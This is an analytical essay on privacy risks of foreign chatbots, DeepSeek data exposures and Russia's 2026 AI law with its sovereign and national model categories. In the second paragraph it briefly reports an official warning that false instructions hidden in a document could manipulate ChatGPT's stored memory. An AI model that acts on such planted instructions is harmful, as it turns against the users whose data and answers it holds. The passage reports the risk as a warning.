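On 18 September 2026 the Ukrainian broadcaster 5 канал carried a second-hand report that people might be reading users' conversations with ChatGPT, perhaps for $50 an hour (Флячик, *Ваш діалог з ChatGPT може читати жива людина*). That would not be surprising, since developers use human ratings to tune their models. How much it matters depends on how many conversations people read and whether someone removes the names first, but a second-hand report is a poor basis for judging either.

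The Interior Ministry sees a bigger danger in the personal details that build up in ChatGPT's memory over time. According to Казаков, the ministry warned in November that these details could form a "digital dossier" and identify even people who use pseudonyms. It added that someone could manipulate the memory by hiding false instructions in a document. Industry experts replied that all search platforms and services build such profiles, according to BFM.ru's *МВД предупредило, что ChatGPT собирает цифровое досье на своих пользователей* (2026).

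DeepSeek raises the same concern about the Chinese government. *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025) reports researchers' warning that code on the chatbot's website could transmit such data. The finding does not show that any data was sent. Lithuania's state security service also names personal data as a concern with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

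More than one country's law can apply to the accountant's question. An American company must obey American courts, and a Chinese company the Chinese authorities. Russian law requires companies that collect Russians' personal data to keep it in Russia, but the government can do little to a company with no office or money there except block it. The 2026 AI law adds storage conditions for some foreign systems, at least in the June text that Известия saw.

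Another proposal would require AI services with more than 500,000 daily users to keep their users' data in Russia. Kirill Chernovol, an expert quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol warned of the risk of rising costs for AI services*, noted that the proposal defined a "message" as any information a user sends or receives, and asked whether that included every question put to an AI. He expected some foreign services to stay out of Russia rather than comply, and thought Roskomnadzor might block others, so a rule meant to protect Russians' data could reduce their access to AI services.

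### The DeepSeek conversations in Google

In July 2026, search optimisation specialist David Konitzny searched Google for pages whose addresses began with the prefix DeepSeek uses for shared chats, and found a large number of other people's conversations. According to the headline of Antipov's 21 July report, a third of those affected lived in Russia.

DeepSeek's sharing feature, not a break-in, exposed the conversations. When a user presses "Share" and selects questions and answers, DeepSeek creates a public page for them. The company warned users at that point that anyone with the link could read the page, but not that search engines might list it. Its privacy policy did mention that automated programs might collect shared conversations, according to Российская газета, though few people are likely to have read it. Many users published conversations they thought they were sending to one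 colleague.

The headline overstated the Russian share. Konitzny found that 31% of the links in his sample led to conversations in Russian and 20% to ones in English. Russian speakers live in many countries, and he warned that the sample was small and did not represent DeepSeek's audience. Baza went through hundreds of the pages and found sensitive material such as work documents, accounts, drafts and conversations about relationships.

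On 22 July Roskomnadzor said it had not restricted DeepSeek in response to the reports because it could act only on a decision by an authorised body and had received none (Парламентская газета, *В Роскомнадзоре заявили, что не ограничивают доступ к DeepSeek*, 2026). This may suggest some official tolerance of a Chinese service, but it does not show Gorelkin's view.

The case is weaker evidence against foreign services than it looks, because a Russian company could design a share button just as badly, and Google could list its pages too. An earlier failure is more damaging to DeepSeek because the users affected had not chosen to share anything. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to anyone on the internet, with chat histories, access keys and more than a million lines of logs. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

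### Domestic services and local models

Using GigaChat or YandexGPT instead of a foreign chatbot would keep users' conversations out of reach of American and Chinese courts, but the company holding them would have to answer to the Russian authorities. Russian law already requires registered online services to store users' messages and hand them to the security services on request.

Whether foreign or Russian access to data is the greater risk depends on the user. An engineer at a defence plant should worry more about a foreign government. A man who asks how to avoid being sent to the front, or a journalist working on a story about corruption, has more to fear from the Russian police, who can arrest him, than from an American company. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* warns that Russians could face penalties for what they ask an AI. For such people, using a domestic model would increase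 the risk. The data security argument for Russian services is therefore much stronger for state bodies and sensitive industries than for the general public.

The accountant's firm can avoid both risks by running a DeepSeek model on its own server, where the client's figures would stay even though the model is Chinese. This is possible because DeepSeek publishes open-weight models as well as offering a website and app, as Громова explains. The firm has to set the model up carefully, because a program that calls DeepSeek's servers still sends them the text, and a local model with web search may send out search terms.

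Anton Frolov, a product manager at the software company Content AI, told Российская газета that some Russian businesses were giving up public chatbots for sensitive work and using models on their own closed systems. Others automatically remove names and commercial details before sending a question. Large models need expensive servers, so most households and small firms will have to use smaller models or rely on models running on someone else's servers.

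A downloaded model also solves part of the access problem, since its developer cannot switch it off from abroad. The developer can still decline to publish the next version. If China closes its strongest open models to foreigners, Russian users will keep the versions they have, but these will slowly go out of date.

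## Domestic models and the 2026 AI law

Russia's first AI law, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026, lets a Russian company adapt a Chinese open-weight model and apply for official status as the developer of a "national" model. This goes further than running a Chinese product such as DeepSeek on a Russian server. The law is important to Gorelkin's case because it settles what counts as the domestic alternative.

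Gorelkin made his clearest known statement in favour of Russian models at the Vladivostok forum on 2 September, about five weeks after the signing. He spoke of Russian models in general. A brief search found no dated statement in which he recommends YandexGPT or GigaChat by name, asks for subsidies for their developers or comments on the bill's drafts, though he may have done so on Telegram or MAX.

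The explicit call to use Russian models came from Sergei Boyarsky, the chair of the information policy committee, rather than from Gorelkin, his first deputy. Boyarsky told Вести on 8 July, the day the Duma passed the law, that Russia was lucky to have Sber and Yandex developing "sovereign models", which he said only three countries had. He wanted as many citizens, organisations and state bodies as possible to use them, so that Russians would not again become dependent on Western products, which he warned could stop obeying Russian law or pull out of Russia. Gorelkin had raised a similar fear about Yandex's foreign shareholders in 2019.

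### From a ban to a support law

The digital ministry's first draft was much stricter than the law. The draft, published on 18 March 2026, covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems in Russia, according to the law firm BGP's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). Sovereign and national models would have had to be created entirely in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, from Russian data, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). The draft also provided for a register of "trusted" models and liability for deepfakes.

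A presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The drafters then removed the provisions on trusted models, the liability rules and a ban on cross-border AI, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 22 June the authorities had dropped the idea of banning foreign models or requiring domestic ones in all of the country's information systems, CNews reported.

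Yandex probably gained most from the rewriting. It has built models on Chinese ones, and under the March wording it would have struggled to get those models classed even as national.

The Duma held the second and third readings on 8 July. The upper house approved the bill on 17 July, and Putin signed it as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. The speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law that left the details to the government and said the Duma must return to the main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's notice *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

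Gorelkin's influence on any of this is hard to identify. Boyarsky presented the bill, so the committee he and Gorelkin sit on was probably responsible for it. But the government sponsored the bill, and the ban was gone more than two weeks before the second reading, when a deputy in Gorelkin's post normally has the most influence. The decision to soften the bill was most likely the government's.

Some of the stricter ideas may be revived. The law firm Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) notes that work continues on other AI bills, including the March draft. It also describes a proposal to treat AI development as a strategic activity, which would require government approval for some foreign investments. As worded in July, the proposal might cover companies that merely use AI components in their products.

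### Sovereign and national models

The law applies to large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs that can serve as a basis for other software and have at least a billion parameters (numbers set during training). ChatGPT, DeepSeek, YandexGPT and GigaChat all meet this definition.

Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), which appeared three days before Putin signed, sets out what a sovereign and a national model have in common:

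- The developer must be a Russian company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without foreign citizenship controls more than 50% of the votes.
- The data centres that process users' requests and store the data must be in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
- The model must have passed a check of its compliance with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

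The ownership test is looser than the one Gorelkin proposed in 2019. His bill capped foreign ownership of a significant internet company at 20%, whereas the AI law lets foreigners hold almost half of a sovereign model's developer. The government argued for roughly that limit when it opposed his cap in 2019. Denuo points out that the new test allows joint ventures with foreign partners.

The Russian developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of the work and be able to reproduce all of it, including the training. According to Denuo, this includes the "matrix of initial coefficients", the numbers from which training starts. The developer of a national model need only determine and modify its essential characteristics, such as the structure, software and adjustable parameters. The government will set the precise list. The components can come from abroad, and can include another company's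 whole model, as long as they carry an open-source licence.

Anton Tkachev, a member of Gorelkin's committee, described sovereign models more strictly, telling the television channel Звезда in *В ГД раскрыли понятия суверенных и национальных моделей ИИ* (2026) that every component was made in Russia, from the hardware to the "brains". The law firms' summaries mention no hardware rule. Such a rule would probably exclude every model, since Russia does not yet make suitable chips.

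The government also has to write the procedure for the values check. A July post on the forum LINUX.ORG.RU called the check perhaps the law's most unusual feature, because it certifies a set of numbers. Nobody can read a model's values from its parameters, so an examiner would presumably question the model and judge its answers, and would then face the difficulty over Bucha. Gorelkin's demand for one transparent procedure addresses this gap and is his most specific known request since the law passed.

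The government can offer developers with either status financial support, property, guarantees, and access to data in state systems for training. These developers may benefit more from the copyright rule, which from 1 March 2027 lets them train sovereign or national models on protected works without the owner's consent, provided that they obtained the copy lawfully or that the work is publicly available without technical barriers. According to LINUX.ORG.RU's interpretation, a Russian start-up without either status might have to negotiate with each rights holder.

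### Where only Russian models may be used

The law lets the government define cases in which only sovereign models, only national ones, or either may be used, but it does not itself list places where foreign models are forbidden. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) names government information systems as an example of the "sensitive" areas this power is meant to cover. Federal laws and presidential acts can also set separate rules for defence, policing, diplomacy and state administration, according to the Moscow news agency Москва's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026).

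SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept the transition period reported in June. If the government reserves a sector for Russian models, models already in use there on 1 March 2027 will be exempt from the restriction until 1 September 2032, provided that the data is processed and stored in Russia.

Under the last condition, an office running a DeepSeek model on its own Russian server could claim the extra time, but one relying on OpenAI's chatbot could not, because the chatbot normally processes what users type on servers abroad. The cut-off date also gives organisations a reason to install systems quickly, since a system installed in February 2027 could run for another five and a half years in a reserved sector, while one installed that April could not.

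A ministry, a bank and a private user choosing a model are in similar positions under this law until March 2027, when the government's power to reserve uses begins, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026).

Private users can choose any of them. The law does not bar them from using ChatGPT, although OpenAI itself restricts access from Russia.

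The bank can also use a foreign model, but its customers' data limits how. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that processing personal data with a foreign AI may count as a cross-border transfer, which the bank would have to report to Roskomnadzor, and that collecting the data first on a foreign server risks breaking the data localisation rules. The bank could fairly safely ask ChatGPT to draft an advertisement, but for loan applications it would do better with GigaChat, YandexGPT or an open-weight model on its own machines. If the government later reserved such work for Russian models, a bank that had not installed its own system might have to buy from Sber, its largest competitor, or from Yandex.

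The ministry is the most likely to lose its choice of model. Once the government reserves state information systems for models with official status, the ministry will have to use one, unless it already runs another model on Russian servers and can use the transition rules. If the government requires a sovereign model for a particular system, GigaChat may be the only candidate. Other rules on state secrets or software purchases could narrow the choice sooner.

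### How Russian the Russian models are

Российская газета reported in July that Roman Kuznetsov of the digital ministry gave YandexGPT as an example of a national model and GigaChat as a sovereign one. Antipov had classified the two companies the same way in June. These are illustrations, not decisions on an application, and they contradict Boyarsky, who called both companies' models sovereign.

The difference comes from how Yandex trains its models. A developer can start with random parameters and let the model learn everything from text, or start with the finished parameters of someone else's model and continue training. According to Yandex's documentation, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), the company started one training process from Qwen-2.5-32B-base, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It started its Alice AI model from the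 larger Qwen3-235B, and says that a full training cycle then takes "an order of magnitude less time" than one that starts from random parameters.

Yandex cannot repeat the training Alibaba did, so a model it builds on Alibaba's does not qualify as sovereign. It can still qualify as national, because national models may include openly licensed foreign models as components.

bne IntelliNews reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, tested five Russian products and concluded that all but GigaChat were built on Qwen. These included T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0, based on Qwen3-32B; the mobile operator MTS's Cotype, based on Qwen-2.5-32B; and the online retailer Wildberries' BerryLM.

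GigaChat's developers have acknowledged that DeepSeek V3 "inspired" their model, but borrowing a published design is very different from borrowing trained parameters. If Sber trained its model from scratch, as its place in the sovereign category implies, it can use DeepSeek's methods and still reproduce the whole process without DeepSeek. Both companies' products may therefore be Russian in ownership and data storage, but only Sber's seems to be Russian in training.

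The national category is a sensible compromise on data and access, since the model has to run in Russian-owned data centres. But Yandex still relies on Alibaba for the next model to build on. If China closed its strongest models to foreigners, Yandex would have to train from scratch to keep up, which it says takes around ten times as long. When Boyarsky warned about getting hooked, he mentioned only Western products.

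The compromise is harder to reconcile with the argument about values. Seredkina and colleagues found that two Russian models, one of them Alice AI, gave more conservative answers on the family than ChatGPT did. If the version of Alice AI they tested began as Qwen, Russian tuning can evidently change a Chinese model's answers to some extent, and a developer need not train a model from scratch to get such answers. It is unclear whether Gorelkin's September remarks used "national model" to mean the legal category or any Russian model. If he meant the legal category, he has already accepted foreign foundations.

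### Quality and computing power

GigaChat's independence may come with lower quality. Novaya Gazeta Europe found its performance inferior and reported that it failed rather basic tasks. bne IntelliNews repeats this finding without giving the tasks or scores, so its account gives little indication of how large the gap is, or whether it matters to someone who wants a letter written in good Russian. A brief search found no current benchmark results or user numbers that would allow a proper comparison with ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

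The Duma has planned its own comparison of Russian and foreign models. *В Госдуме проверят возможности ИИ для работы депутатов* (2026), published by the Moscow news site m24.ru on 28 October, reports that the models will be compared at analysing laws, preparing reference material and handling citizens' appeals. These tasks are closer to a ministry's daily work than most benchmarks are. For the result to be useful, the Duma would need to publish the tasks and have people mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also need to handle the citizens' letters carefully, since they contain the kind of personal data that lawyers advise against sending to a foreign service.

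The main reason for pessimism is a shortage of computing power. Western sanctions have barred Nvidia's leading AI chips from Russia since 2022. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first, and the Russian company Baikal does not expect to launch its AI accelerators until about 2029 or 2030. Electricity is also short, and utilities in the Moscow region, where most of the developers are based, are refusing to connect new data centres.

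bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5–2.5 billion, against 2026 capital spending of $635–665 billion by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The ratio is at least 250 to 1. It overstates the gap somewhat, because the American figure includes buildings and other equipment, but no plausible correction would close it. All of Russia's data centres together have a capacity of 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, and a single xAI campus outside Memphis already runs at 1.3.

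Starting from Qwen is a rational response to this shortage, since it saves most of the training time. The shortage also makes it harder to build models that qualify as sovereign. The government can reserve a use for such models, but that would not give Sber faster chips, and officials could have to work with a weaker model.

### Monopoly and state control

Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian industry, wants domestic technology to succeed but attacked the law. She wrote on Telegram that it would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, gave the government too much power and ignored security. She predicted "the collapse of the domestic AI industry". That seems exaggerated for a law that mostly provides support, but Firm.One shares her concern about monopoly. Entry to the market is already expensive, and state aid and reserved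 sectors could make the favoured developers dominant enough to face action under competition law.

Kasperskaya also complained that the law barely protects people from automated decisions about their rights. Gorelkin's October proposal for a right to human review would add some of that protection.

The other objection is political. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* argues that Russia is turning AI into an instrument of state ideology and propaganda. The group is hardly neutral, but the law does give the state leverage, because a developer that fails the values check loses access to reserved sectors, state support and the copyright exemption. Russian models refused many political questions before the law existed, and the check gives their developers another reason to be cautious. The check does not apply to companies that forgo the status, so the law does not censor every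 model in the country.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defended the values requirement, telling Interfax that the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields. Tkachev responded to the complaint about weak models by saying that the national category lets Russians adopt the best international practice, and Yandex's use of Qwen supports his claim.

Yevgeny Revenko, a deputy head of United Russia's group in the Duma, said of foreign services on 29 July that the law "doesn't ban anything" and stood for digital sovereignty rather than isolation, according to РИА Новости's *Закон об ИИ не запрещает использование зарубежных платформ, заявил депутат* (2026). This describes the law's text accurately. But Thotahewage and Tarasenko caution that the government's list could extend well beyond state information systems, and organisations in any sector it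 named would eventually have to give up their foreign models.
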